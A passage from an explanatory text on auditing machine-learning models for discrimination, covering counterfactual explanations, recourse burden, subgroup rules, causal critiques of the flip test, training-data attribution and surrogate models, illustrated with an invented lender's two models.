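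Of the 40 applicants who fail the flip test under model D, 20 are refused members of group B, for whom this statement is true. The other 20 are approved members of group A, whom the lender would have refused as members of group B. A lender that explained only its refusals would never tell them this. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that people should get a counterfactual explanation whether the decision went for or against them.

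Nobody fails the flip test under model P, despite the 40-point gap in approvals. An explanation can reveal the penalty on the district only if the software also tries changing other features.

### Searching for the smallest change

Many combinations of changes would turn a refusal into an approval, and most of them are useless as explanations. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the altered record $x'$ that is closest to the person's actual record $x$ and gives the desired output $y'$:

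$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term measures how far the model's output is from the desired output $y'$, and the second measures how much of the record has changed. The software keeps the model's weights fixed and solves the problem repeatedly, raising $\lambda$ each time, until the output is close enough to $y'$.

The distance $d$ determines what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues suggest

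$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature $k$ from its median. Dividing by it makes a \$5,000 rise in income count for less when incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences also tends to concentrate the change in a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

They tried this on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the law school entrance test. For each of five students, they searched for the changes that would produce an average predicted grade. With an ordinary squared distance, the search returned impossible earlier grades, such as 8.4 and −1.6. With the distance above, it did not change earlier grades. For the three white students, the search changed only the test score, but for the two Black students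 it changed both the test score and their race, from Black to white.

Wachter and colleagues point out that these explanations can show that a decision depended on race but cannot show that it didn't. If the smallest change includes race, the model's treatment of that person depends on race, since otherwise a smaller change would have been enough. But the white students' explanations never mentioned race, even though they came from the same model. The same happens with Model D. A refused member of group A would gain nothing by joining group B, so the smallest change for that person will never include group membership.

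### DiCE: several counterfactuals at once

Our refused applicant has two equally small counterfactuals under model D: having a steady job, or belonging to group A. Software that returns only the first one hides the penalty. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) present in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, reduces this risk by searching for a set of $k$ counterfactuals that differ from each other:

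$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_k} \; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{loss}\big(f(c_i), y\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}$$

The three terms do the following:

- The loss penalises counterfactuals that do not get the desired decision. It falls to zero once the output is safely past the cut-off, so the search has no reason to make extreme changes just to push the output further.
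- The distance keeps the counterfactuals close to the person's record. Numerical features use the MAD, as before. A categorical feature, such as race or type of job, adds 1 if it changes and 0 if it does not, and DiCE averages over the features.
- The determinant of the matrix $K$ measures diversity. For two counterfactuals it equals $1 - 1/(1+d)^2$, where $d$ is the distance between them, so two identical ones score 0.

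Under model D, "had a steady job" and "belonged to group A" differ in two of the three features, so their distance is 2/3 and their diversity is 0.64. This diversity makes DiCE more likely to offer both. Mothilal and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.5 and $\lambda_2$ to 1. The software starts from random records and improves them step by step, using the slope of the model's output. It then undoes small changes to numerical features that aren't needed to change the decision.

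A user can limit the search by setting a permitted range for a feature ("income cannot rise above \$200,000") or by listing the features that may change. DiCE otherwise treats features as independent, so it can suggest gaining a degree without getting older. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such suggestions afterwards, using simple causal rules that the user supplies.

One example comes from a neural network trained on the COMPAS data. It predicted that an African-American woman over 45, with ten earlier offences and a felony charge, would reoffend. DiCE returned four records that would have changed the prediction. In one, the only difference was that she was Caucasian, so the model failed a flip test. In another, she had nine earlier offences and faced a misdemeanour charge. In a third, she was Hispanic and had no earlier offences.

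The third record is weaker evidence than the first, because the drop from ten offences to none might have changed the decision without the change of race. DiCE's diversity term can favour changes that don't affect the decision. Suppose a model ignored group membership but the column was still in the data. If DiCE gave our applicant the counterfactual "had a steady job" twice, adding "and belonged to group A" to one of them would raise diversity by 0.44 and the distance term by only 0.08. The final clean-up would not remove the addition, since it restores only numerical features. An auditor who finds a change of race in a DiCE counterfactual should therefore put the original race back and run the model again.

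### What the search may not change, it cannot name

People usually want counterfactuals as advice, and they cannot act on advice to change their race. Mothilal and colleagues expect users to lock features that people cannot change. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (Cavus and Yardimci, 2026) treats a fixed protected attribute as a requirement of *recourse*, meaning a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision. Fixing the attribute makes sense for advice, but it hides direct discrimination, because a search that cannot change the protected attribute cannot show that changing it would have changed the decision, however heavily the model relies on it.

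With the group locked, model D's explanation for our applicant is "Had you had a steady job, you would have got the loan." This is true and useful, but it doesn't show that ten people in group A with a high income and no steady job got the loan. If the lender also locks the district, on the grounds that people can't be expected to move, model P's explanation is the same.

An auditor should therefore run the search twice to get two kinds of evidence about groups. Letting every feature change shows which features affect the model's decision, while allowing only realistic changes shows what people would have to change to get a different decision.

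### Counting which features have to change

PreCoF, short for Predictive Counterfactual Fairness, uses the unlocked kind of search. Goethals, Martens and Calders developed it in 2023, and Goethals (2024) summarises it in the doctoral thesis *Explaining prediction models to address ethical issues in business and society*. It has two stages:

1. The auditor looks for counterfactuals that change the protected attribute. Goethals calls what they reveal explicit bias, which corresponds to direct discrimination.
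2. The auditor trains the model without the protected attribute, generates counterfactuals for each group, and compares how often each remaining feature changes. A feature that has to change much more often for one group may be a proxy, and Goethals calls this implicit bias.

In model D, all 30 refused members of group B have a smallest counterfactual that includes changing their group to A. That change alone would reverse the decision for 20 of them. The other 10 have neither asset and would also need one. *On Explaining Unfairness* describes explicit bias more narrowly, as counterfactuals that change only the protected attribute, so only those 20 cases would count.

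Model P lacks the protected attribute, so the second stage applies. If we list every smallest counterfactual for every refused applicant, and count moving house as one change, the district appears for 27 of the 28 refused members of group B and for 3 of the 12 in group A. PreCoF therefore finds the proxy that the flip test misses. This result depends on the distance measure, because if the software counted moving house as even a slightly larger change than finding a job, the district would disappear from every list.

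### Burden: how much has to change

Burden is the average size of the change that refused members of a group would need in order to be accepted, so it can reveal unequal treatment without showing which feature is responsible. Calculating it requires only the realistic kind of search.

Suppose applicants to the invented lender can change only their income and job, and each counts as one change. Under model P, a refused applicant with one asset needs only the other. An applicant with neither needs one change in the south but two in the north, where one asset is not enough. The 12 refused members of group A need 13 changes in total, an average of 1.08, and the 28 in group B need 37, an average of 1.32. Burden therefore shows a disadvantage to group B that the flip test scores as zero.

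The difference looks small for a model that refuses more than twice as many people in one group as in the other. Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, explain why. An average over refused people ignores how many people the model refuses. They propose multiplying it by the refusal rate:

$$C_g = E\big[\delta(x, x') \mid \text{refused}, g\big] \times \big(1 - P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid g)\big)$$

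Here $\delta$ is the size of the change. The result is the average change across the whole group, counting approved people as zero. Under model P it is 0.33 for group A and 0.93 for group B.

The example shows a worse problem with the simple average, which makes a group's burden look lighter when people who are close to approval are unjustly refused. The 18 creditworthy people in group B whom P refuses because of the penalty need only one change each, while the 10 people in B with neither asset need 1.9 changes on average, so including the 18 lowers the group's burden.

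Barrainkua and colleagues also want a measure that ignores people whom the lender is right to refuse. Their *social burden* is the average change needed per creditworthy member of a group, counting zero for those the model accepts. It equals the average change among creditworthy people the model refuses, multiplied by the share of creditworthy people it refuses (one minus the true positive rate). All 20 creditworthy people whom P refuses need one change, so the simple average is 1 in both groups. The social burden, however, is 0.07 for group A and 0.60 for group B, because P refuses a larger share of the creditworthy people in group B.

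| Average number of changes | Model D, group A | Model D, group B | Model P, group A | Model P, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per refused applicant (burden) | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.08 | 1.32 |
| Per member of the group | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Per creditworthy member (social burden) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 |

These numbers don't show what causes unequal burdens. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* notes that such burdens can arise without any intent to discriminate, because of where a model's cut-off falls relative to groups with different characteristics. Equal numbers can also be misleading, because a distance computed from the data does not measure how hard a change is to make. Finding a steady job counts as one change for everybody, but it may be much harder for people in one group.

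### Rules for whole subgroups

An average can hide a small group of people for whom advice never works. Two methods look for such groups by examining the same change across many people. AReS (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) summarises a model's recourse as a short set of rules for different subpopulations, balancing accuracy, readability and the difficulty of the changes. FACTS (Fairness-Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups) builds on AReS, according to *FACEGroup* (2024), a paper on a related method.

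FACTS first finds combinations of feature values that are common in the data, such as "no high income and no steady job". It then tries out a range of actions on the refused members of each combination, and compares the protected groups within it. The *effectiveness* of an action $a$ in a set of people $G$ is the share whom it would get accepted:

$$\text{eff}(a, G) = \frac{|\{x \in G : f(a(x)) = 1\}|}{|G|}$$

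Finally, FACTS ranks the subgroups by the size of the difference, so that an auditor can read the worst cases first.

Among model P's applicants with neither asset, the action "get a steady job" works for 9 of the 10 in group A and 1 of the 10 in group B. This difference is much starker than the one between burdens of 1.08 and 1.32, and a loan officer would understand it immediately. But it is less reliable, because a search through hundreds of subgroups and actions will turn up some large differences by chance, especially in subgroups as small as 10 people.

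### Fair decisions and fair recourse

Experiments show that correcting a model's approval rates often fails to even out the burdens. Barrainkua and colleagues trained a neural network on the Adult data and measured social burden with three methods of finding counterfactuals. They then applied a correction that Hardt and colleagues had designed to achieve equal opportunity. It equalised the true positive rates for men and women, but at zero, because the corrected model approved practically nobody. With Wachter and colleagues' search method, the social burden of the worse-off sex rose from 1.29 to 1.65.

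Their own method, which does not use the protected attribute, retrains the model with extra weight on qualified people who would need large changes. It cut the worse-off sex's social burden to 0.79 without reducing accuracy, but the gap between the sexes grew from 0.04 to 0.21. They argue that the lower burden matters more than the wider gap, because making things worse for the better-off group can always close a gap.

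Cavus and Yardimci compared three types of model, three search methods and three ways of correcting the training data, on Adult and four credit data sets. They kept the protected attribute fixed and analysed 3,357 counterfactuals. The type of model made no statistically significant difference to the gap in burden, but the search method did. Gaps were largest with the method that picks the most similar accepted person from the data, and close to zero with a method that builds new records through simulated evolution. A crude search can therefore mislead an auditor by creating a gap in burden that is absent from the model. If one group has few accepted members in the data, the nearest of them will be far from a rejected member, even when a small change would be enough for that person to be accepted.

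Reweighting the training data often made decisions fairer. In a logistic regression on Taiwanese credit data, women's true positive rate rose from 73% of men's to 91%. But across the experiments, reweighting increased the average gap in distance from 0.0076 to 0.0121. Both gaps are tiny on a scale from 0 to 1, so although the study suggests that fairer decisions don't guarantee fairer recourse, it is weaker evidence that they seriously harm it. Cavus and Yardimci recommend a different correction, which duplicates or drops the records of people near the cut-off. But two of the improvements they cite, in the number of features changed and in the margin past the cut-off, were not statistically significant. On the Adult data, the correction also overshot, raising women's true positive rate to between 1.6 and 1.8 times men's.

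Other researchers leave the model alone and try to make the explanations themselves fair. *Explain it in the Same Way!* (2022) generates counterfactuals that are about equally complex for each protected group. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, try to combine fairness to individuals with fairness to groups. Their software learns by trial and error to produce a list of up to five actions for everyone whom the model turned down. They turn two ideas from FACTS into goals:

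- *Equal effectiveness* requires that similar shares of each group can reverse the decision. In the individual version, people choose whichever listed action suits them best. In the group version, everyone in a group has to use the same action.
- *Equal choice of recourse* requires that each group has the same number of workable actions, meaning actions that succeed for at least 60% of the group.

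The hybrid version combines individual effectiveness with equal choice. On the Adult data, with race as the protected attribute, it gave 99% of one group and 100% of the other a way to reverse the decision. On Alzheimer's disease data, with gender as the protected attribute, it did so for 85% and 86%, compared with about 61% of both groups when the software aimed only at equal choice. Both groups had the same number of workable actions in every test.

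The goals are less demanding than their names suggest. Individual effectiveness measures how many people find something that works, not whether similar people receive similar advice. Under model P, a list containing the single action "get a high income and a steady job" would work for everyone the lender refused. It would therefore satisfy both goals perfectly, although nine of the 10 people in group A with neither asset need only one of the two. Ezzeddine and colleagues do check the size of the changes separately, and find only small differences between groups. However, some of their changes are not really actions. The software could alter a person's age at their latest arrest in a set of criminal justice data, and the result of a memory test in the Alzheimer's data.

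Fair explanations of an unfair model also make the unfairness harder to see. Ezzeddine and colleagues recognise this danger and train their models to be fair first. An auditor should want explanations that have not been evened out, because the difference between "get a job" and "get a job and a high income" reveals that model P is unfair.

### Can race or sex change while everything else stays the same?

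All these methods assume that the protected attribute is one entry in a record, which we can change separately from the rest. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) reject that assumption in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They mainly criticize causal diagrams, in which arrows connect causes to effects, but they see the same mistake in talk of proxies and in most interpretations of experiments on discrimination.

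In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of the men who applied to its graduate programmes and 35% of the women. The gap vanished within individual departments; it arose because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into. The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this as two routes from sex to admission, one direct and one through the choice of department, and treats the direct one as discrimination. To isolate the direct route, we can use a flip test, in which we imagine everyone applying to the same department and change only the sex on the form.

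The calculation relies on *modularity*, the assumption that we can alter one arrow while the others keep working as before. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the expectation that men do mathematics is part of what it means, socially, to be a man or a woman. Choosing certain departments is therefore not an effect of sex in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. Similarly, they argue, it makes little sense to measure the effect of being Catholic while "controlling for" belief in the resurrection, because that belief is part of what Catholicism is, even if individual Catholics reject it. They think we should first set out what makes up a social category, and then argue about which ways of acting on it are wrong. *The Fairness Field Guide* adds that these categories have no agreed definition.

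Causal modellers can accept part of this criticism, because many of them also think that the flip test holds too much fixed. Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes the protected attribute and lets its consequences change too. For a member of group B with features $x$, it requires

$$P\big(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow A} = 1 \mid x, G = B\big) = P\big(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow B} = 1 \mid x, G = B\big)$$

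where $\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow A}$ is the decision the person would have received after growing up, as it were, in group A.

To apply this to model P, we have to assume how group membership affects where people live. Suppose group membership affects only the address, and anyone who would live in the north as a member of A would also live there as a member of B. Of the 20 people in group B with one asset, 18 live in the north. As members of A, only two would, so 16 refusals would become approvals. By the same reasoning, 16 approvals in group A would become refusals. Model P therefore fails for 32 of the 80 applicants, although it passed the flip test for all of them.

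In path-specific methods, the analyst decides which routes from the protected attribute to the decision are unfair and excludes the effect of the others. Someone who thought the district was a legitimate consideration would count only the direct route, as the flip test does, and model P would pass. But the district has nothing to do with repayment in the invented town, so the route through it is hard to defend.

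Both approaches depend on a correct causal diagram, and *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) notes that accurate ones are hard to build. Both also leave open whether the burden is equal across groups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* cites work showing that a counterfactually fair model can still require larger changes from one group than from another.

Letting the address follow the group does not fully answer Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, because it still treats the group as a separate thing that causes the address. In *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) try to answer the objection directly by modelling race as a summary of more specific features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. Changing a colour from red to blue always changes its shade too, but redness can still be a cause. Likewise, changing someone's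 race means changing some of the features that make it up. In one experiment, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more calls. On this account, changing the name was one way of changing race.

The analyst has to state which features make up the category, and others can then dispute the list. If living in the north is part of what it means to belong to group B, a proper flip moves people to the other group's usual district as well. The number of decisions that change depends on what we allow to change with the group:

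| What changes along with the group | Model D | Model P |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (flip test) | 40 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| The address, as far as the group influences it (counterfactual fairness, under the assumptions above) | 40 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| The address in every case, as part of the group's meaning (Mossé and colleagues' approach) | 40 of 80 | 36 of 80 |

Model D gets the same result every time, and the dispute does little to weaken the evidence from a failed flip test. A failure shows that the software's output depends on the entry in one column, and showing this requires no theory of race or sex. The positions differ on what a pass shows. For a causal modeller, a pass rules out the direct route but leaves the others to be examined. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument implies that a pass may not even show that the model ignores the group, because a model that penalises people for living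 where group B lives may be responding to what makes them members of group B.

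## Explanations drawn from the training data

Influence scores and counterfactuals show how a finished model responds to a person's record, but not why training produced a model that responds that way. Suppose model P learned its penalty on the north district from records of 80 past applicants, instead of the invented lender writing it by hand. These applicants have the same mix of features and groups as the current 80. Case-based and demographic explanations use those training records, as does training-data attribution, which estimates how the model would change if certain records were missing.

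### Looking up similar people

Dodge and colleagues generated their case-based explanations with a nearest-neighbour search:

1. The software looks for training records with exactly the same features as the person's.
2. If it finds any, it reports how many there are and what percentage have the label that the model predicted.
3. If it finds none, it shows the features and label of the single closest record.

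The model of reoffending used only five features, each with a handful of categories, and 4,222 training records, so exact matches were common. A lender whose model used dozens of features, each with many possible values, would usually reach the third step, where the explanation depends entirely on one past customer and on how the software measures closeness.

Our refused applicant from group B has a high income, no steady job and a home in the north. Ten past applicants match on all three features, nine from group B and one from group A. If the stored labels are past decisions made by P's rule, the lender refused all ten, and the explanation is that 100% of identical applicants got the same answer. If the labels record repayment, all ten repaid, which contradicts the refusal. Such contradictions also occur in real data, for 16% of the people in Dodge and colleagues' test set.

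The first version makes the penalty look like established practice. The second shows that the model rejects people who repay. But a reader would not learn that the district is the reason, or that nine of the ten belong to group B, unless the lender added this information.

The second version also assumes that somebody once lent to those ten people. If P's rule was already in force, the lender refused them and has no repayment labels for them. The search then returns the closest customers who did get a loan, such as people in the south with a high income and no steady job. These customers all repaid, but a loan officer can dismiss the comparison because they live in a different district.

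The search results also depend on which features are matched. Suppose the past decisions followed model D's rule, which penalises group B directly. A search that matches on group membership and the other three features finds nine people, all from group B and all refused. If the search ignores group membership, it also finds the one matching member of group A, who got the loan. If it ignores district as well, it finds 20 people, ten from group B who were all refused and ten from group A who were all approved. Matching on the protected attribute therefore hides direct discrimination, just as a SHAP background made up only of group B does.

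### Percentages for each characteristic

For a demographic explanation, the software takes each category of each feature and calculates the share of matching training records that have the predicted label. For a refusal by the invented lender, the predicted label is "refused" or "defaulted", depending on what the records contain:

| Past applicants | Refused under P's rule | Refused under D's rule | Defaulted |
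|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| No steady job | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| North district | 75% | 70% | 25% |
| South district | 25% | 30% | 25% |
| Group A | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Group B | 70% | 75% | 25% |

The last column shows that people in the north default exactly as often as people in the south, so the district is no reason to refuse anyone. Neither SHAP nor a counterfactual can supply this information, which gives a reader who already knows that the model penalises the north grounds to object. The first two columns instead make a northern address look like a risk, because they show a refusal rate of 75% in the north.

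The first two columns are also nearly the same, although P's rule never uses group membership and D's rule never uses the district. District and group are so closely correlated that either rule produces high refusal rates for both. These percentages therefore can't be used to tell direct from indirect discrimination.

The percentages also don't describe the applicant's own case, since, as Dodge and colleagues point out, everyone who receives the same decision gets the same percentages. Both kinds of explanation depend only on the prediction and the stored records, so the lender could give the same explanations if the model had refused the applicant by tossing a coin. Because they describe the data rather than the model's reasoning, they can expose biased records or make biased records seem authoritative, depending on what the labels record. Dodge and colleagues suggest that such explanations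 may help by drawing attention to problems in the data and taking some of the blame off the algorithm. That view seems too lenient toward a lender that chose to train its model on its own past refusals.

### Estimating the model without certain records

Training-data attribution does involve the model. Let $F(\theta)$ be the gap between the groups' approval rates on test data, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and let $\theta_{-S}$ be the weights that training would produce without a set of records $S$. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, define the responsibility of $S$ for the gap as

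$$R(S) = \frac{F(\theta) - F(\theta_{-S})}{F(\theta)}$$

A responsibility of 1 means that the gap disappears without those records, and a negative value means that it grows. The obvious way to calculate this is to delete the records and train again, but an auditor who wants to compare thousands of sets would have to train thousands of models. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the usual substitute, a technique from statistics that estimates how the weights would shift if one record counted slightly more or less. Applied to the gap, the estimate is

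$$F(\theta_{-S}) - F(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla F(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \sum_{z \in S} \nabla L(z, \theta)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training records and $L(z, \theta)$ is the model's error on record $z$. The slope $\nabla L$ measures how much that error changes as each weight changes. $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average error, and its inverse converts the summed slopes into the distance the weights would move. $\nabla F$ converts that movement into a change in the gap. The method needs an error that varies smoothly with the weights, which rules out decision trees. It also needs a smooth version of the gap, because actual approval rates jump whenever somebody crosses the cut-off.

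The formula adds up the effects of deleting single records, as if deleting one made no difference to the effect of deleting another, so its total can be badly wrong. Suppose the lender trains a support vector machine on income, job and district, with past decisions by P's rule as labels. This type of classifier places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest records on either side, and here it reproduces P's decisions exactly. Deleting either the ten past applicants who match ours or the ten northerners with only a job changes nothing, because the classifier learns the same penalty from whichever ten remain. Deleting all 20 removes the penalty and closes the 40-point gap, although the effects of deleting them one at a time add up to zero.

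The records that cause a disparity may not belong to the people it harms. Even deleting all 40 members of group B would not change the model, because it would still learn to penalise the north from the two refused northerners in group A who have one asset.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found the same problem with sums of individual scores. Pradhan and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a second-order term for correlations between records in a set.

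### Gopher: searching for responsible groups of records

Pradhan and colleagues used these estimates in a system called Gopher, which looks for sets of records that a person can describe, such as "women aged 45 or over". It starts with single conditions, merges them in pairs, and drops any combination that covers too few records or has less responsibility than either of its parts. It ranks the remaining sets by responsibility divided by the share of the data each covers, and skips sets that largely repeat a higher-ranked one.

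Gopher was tested on three data sets, with demographic parity as the fairness metric. The model was retrained to measure the true effect of each deletion. The first data set, German credit, covers 1,000 bank customers, and a logistic regression trained on it favoured people aged 45 or over. Women in that age range made up 5% of the training records, and deleting their records cut the gap between the age groups by 55%. Older men who had paid back all their credit on time made up another 6%, and deleting their records cut the gap by 36%.

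Pradhan and colleagues found that most of the older people in these sets were labeled as good risks, and suggested that the records may contain errors, but the method doesn't show that they do. If these women really were good risks, deleting their records narrows the gap only by withholding accurate information from the model. Gopher can also propose changing records instead of deleting them. For these women, it proposed changing the records to describe men under 45, which cut the gap by 42%. This may help locate the source of a disparity, but it doesn't correct a mistake.

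The Adult data have a known defect: they give household income for married people, and more of the married people are men. Deleting everyone who was married, about 47% of the records, almost completely removed the gap between the sexes. Gopher left this set off its list because it was so large. For a small neural network, deleting the best set Gopher reported cut the gap by 12%, and deleting another, divorced or separated women aged 45 or over, cut it by 11%. Preferring small sets is reasonable when an auditor is looking for isolated errors, but here it excluded the set closest to the defect.

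The third data set records 72,548 people whom New York police stopped, and the model predicts whether an officer frisked them, so the labels are human decisions, like the lender's past refusals. Gopher's three best sets contained people from the disadvantaged racial group whom officers had frisked and people from the advantaged group whom they had not. The highest-ranked set covered 17% of the records and accounted for 26% of the gap. A simpler method, a decision tree fitted to the first-order influence scores, did slightly better. Its best set covered 13% of the records and accounted for 27% of the gap.

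The second-order estimates were close to the results of retraining when a deletion barely changed the model, and for small deletions they were up to 10,000 times faster. But they greatly underestimated the true effects for neural networks. In the most direct test of whether influence can find bad records, Pradhan and colleagues planted harmful ones, sorted the data into clusters, and ranked the clusters by estimated influence. The top two clusters contained almost 70% of the planted records, while a standard outlier detector found none.

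### Unlearning for random forests

Influence functions do not work for random forests, so Surve and Pradhan (2024), in *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning*, estimate the effect of a deletion differently. Machine unlearning updates a trained model so that it becomes what it would have been without certain records. Their measure of a set's contribution,

$$\phi_S = \frac{|F(h_{-S})| - |F(h)|}{|F(h)|}$$

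is Gopher's responsibility with the sign reversed and the direction of the gap ignored, where $h$ is the original forest and $h_{-S}$ the updated one. The update relies on a special type of random forest:

1. Training chooses the splits near the top of each tree at random, so they rarely depend on particular records.
2. Each branching point stores counts of the records that reach it and of their labels.
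3. When an auditor deletes a set of records, the software updates the counts and checks whether a different split would now be better.
4. It retrains only the branches where that is the case.

Surve and Pradhan first tried this on three data sets and added two more in *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (2025). The table gives the top-ranked set in each, among sets covering 5% to 15% of the training records, with demographic parity as the metric:

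| Data set | Protected attribute | Records deleted | Share of records | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Age | Overdrawn account and many dependants | 5.0% | 98% |
| Adult | Sex | Men with a bachelor's degree | 11.7% | 52% |
| New York police stops | Race | Women | 6.5% | 100% |
| Californian incomes | Sex | Private-sector employees working overtime | 14.7% | 27% |
| Medical expenditure | Race | Cancer diagnosis but no chronic bronchitis | 5.9% | 81% |

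Deleting these sets lowered accuracy by at most about 4%. For comparison, Surve and Pradhan deleted everyone in the disadvantaged group who had an unfavourable label. In the Adult data, this removed 40% of the records and reduced the gap by 74%, but lowered accuracy by close to 15%. In the police data, it produced a disparity eight times as large in the opposite direction.

The large reductions do not show that the method found the cause of the disparity. In the German credit data, removing any one of the top five sets reduced the gap by between 90% and 98%, and none of the five descriptions mentions age. The five sets can't each be the source of nearly all of the gap. The gap was only about ten percentage points in a data set of 1,000 people, so if the test set held a fifth of them, the gap amounted to roughly eight decisions. The search also scored about 2,300 candidate sets, so, as with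 FACTS, some of the largest effects may be due to chance.

Some of the sets are also hard to interpret as evidence of bias. People with cancer need a lot of medical care, and a model that predicts medical use should learn from them. Deleting every woman from the police data removes the racial gap, but this does not show that anything is wrong with the women's records.

The result also depends on the fairness metric. Surve and Pradhan repeated the search with equalized odds and with predictive parity, which requires that favourable predictions be correct equally often in each group. In the German credit data, the three metrics led to largely different sets. In the Adult data, deleting married people in executive and managerial jobs reduced the equalized-odds gap by 96%, whereas no set reduced the predictive-parity gap by more than 2.3%. The police data were the only data in which all three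 metrics led to the same set, the women.

When Surve and Pradhan compared unlearning with full retraining on 2,000 sets from the German credit data, the results mostly agreed, but for medium-sized sets they differed by up to 25%. Their unlearning method is exact in that it produces each possible forest with the same probability as retraining would, but two forests trained on the same records can still differ. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) criticise traditional attribution methods for ignoring this randomness and estimate how deletions change the range of models that training might produce. More simply, an auditor could train several models with the suspect records and several without, and check that the difference between the two batches is larger than the differences within each.

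### Changing labels instead of deleting records

If past decisions were prejudiced, the training labels that record them are wrong, but the rest of each record may be accurate. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, therefore ask whether one person's prediction would change if a few training labels were different. In linear regression, a prediction is exactly a weighted sum of the training labels, so the weights show which labels most affect that person's prediction. The researchers combine this ranking with a second, based on how similarly the neural network's units respond to the person and to each training record. They then flip the highest-ranked labels, retrain the network and check whether the prediction changes.

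In the German credit data, flipping a single training label changed the prediction for 38 of 182 people, and a search through every permitted flip found no one else whose prediction would change. In four larger data sets, flipping up to 0.1% of the labels changed the prediction for between 9% and 22% of people. Influence functions were too slow to compare, taking between one and 70 hours per person on a small data set about students.

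An auditor can apply this test to people who pass the flip test, so it may be useful for examining models like P. But a changed prediction shows only that the decision was fragile, since the flipped labels may have been correct. The test is also weakest where prejudice was most consistent. All ten past applicants who match ours have the label "refused", so at least eight refusals remain after one or two flips, and a model that follows the majority will still refuse our applicant.

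## Simplified models and rules, and their uneven accuracy across groups

Influence scores, counterfactuals and training records each explain part of a model's behaviour. A surrogate model, which is a simpler model that imitates the original, offers a complete set of rules short enough to read. But a surrogate that closely matches the original on average can be badly wrong for one group.

### Fitting a simple model to a complex one

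*Explainable Deep Learning* (2020), a field guide, calls this technique model distillation. It has three steps:

1. The developer runs the complex model on a set of records and stores its outputs.
2. The developer trains a simple model on the same records, with the stored outputs in place of the true labels.
3. The developer compares the two models on records that neither has seen.

The simple model is usually a decision tree, a rule list or a generalised additive model. A decision tree sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions. A rule list is a chain of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a person determines the prediction. A generalised additive model has one curve per feature, and it adds up the curves' values for a person to get a score. All three describe the whole original model, unlike LIME, which fits a new local surrogate around each person.

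In its simplest form, fidelity is the share of people for whom the surrogate $g$ makes the same decision as the model $f$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

Researchers also use the AUC to measure how well the surrogate ranks the people whom the model approves above those whom it refuses.

Surrogates can help to show whether a penalty is justified. In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) trained one readable model to imitate a black box's risk scores and another to predict real outcomes, then looked for differences between the two. With model P, the imitation would penalise the north district, while the model trained on repayment would give the district no weight. Tan and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, two sets of police data and loans from Lending Club. It doesn't require access to the model, but it does require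 a file of past scores that includes the features the model used. Their statistical test suggested that the public COMPAS data lack at least one important feature.

### How a surrogate can hide a 40-point gap

Suppose an auditor wants one short rule that imitates model P. "Approve anyone with a high income or a steady job" agrees with P on 60 of the 80 applicants, so its fidelity is 75%. But it agrees with P on 95% of group A and only 55% of group B. The rule approves 75% of each group, which looks like equal treatment, while P approves 70% of A and 30% of B. The 20 applicants on whom the rule and P disagree all have exactly one asset and live in the north. The rule also predicts perfectly who will repay, so it describes the model the lender should have been using instead of P.

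Other short rules have the same fidelity but give different impressions of how P treats the groups:

| Surrogate: approve anyone with... | Fidelity | Fidelity in A | Fidelity in B | Approved in A | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a high income or a steady job | 75% | 95% | 55% | 75% | 75% |
| a high income and a steady job | 75% | 55% | 95% | 25% | 25% |
| a high income | 75% | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
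| a home in the south | 75% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 10% |

Software that maximises average fidelity would rank these rules equally, although three of them show no gap in approvals and the last shows a gap twice as large as the real one. A longer rule list can reproduce P exactly by approving people with both assets, refusing people with neither, and approving the rest only if they live in the south.

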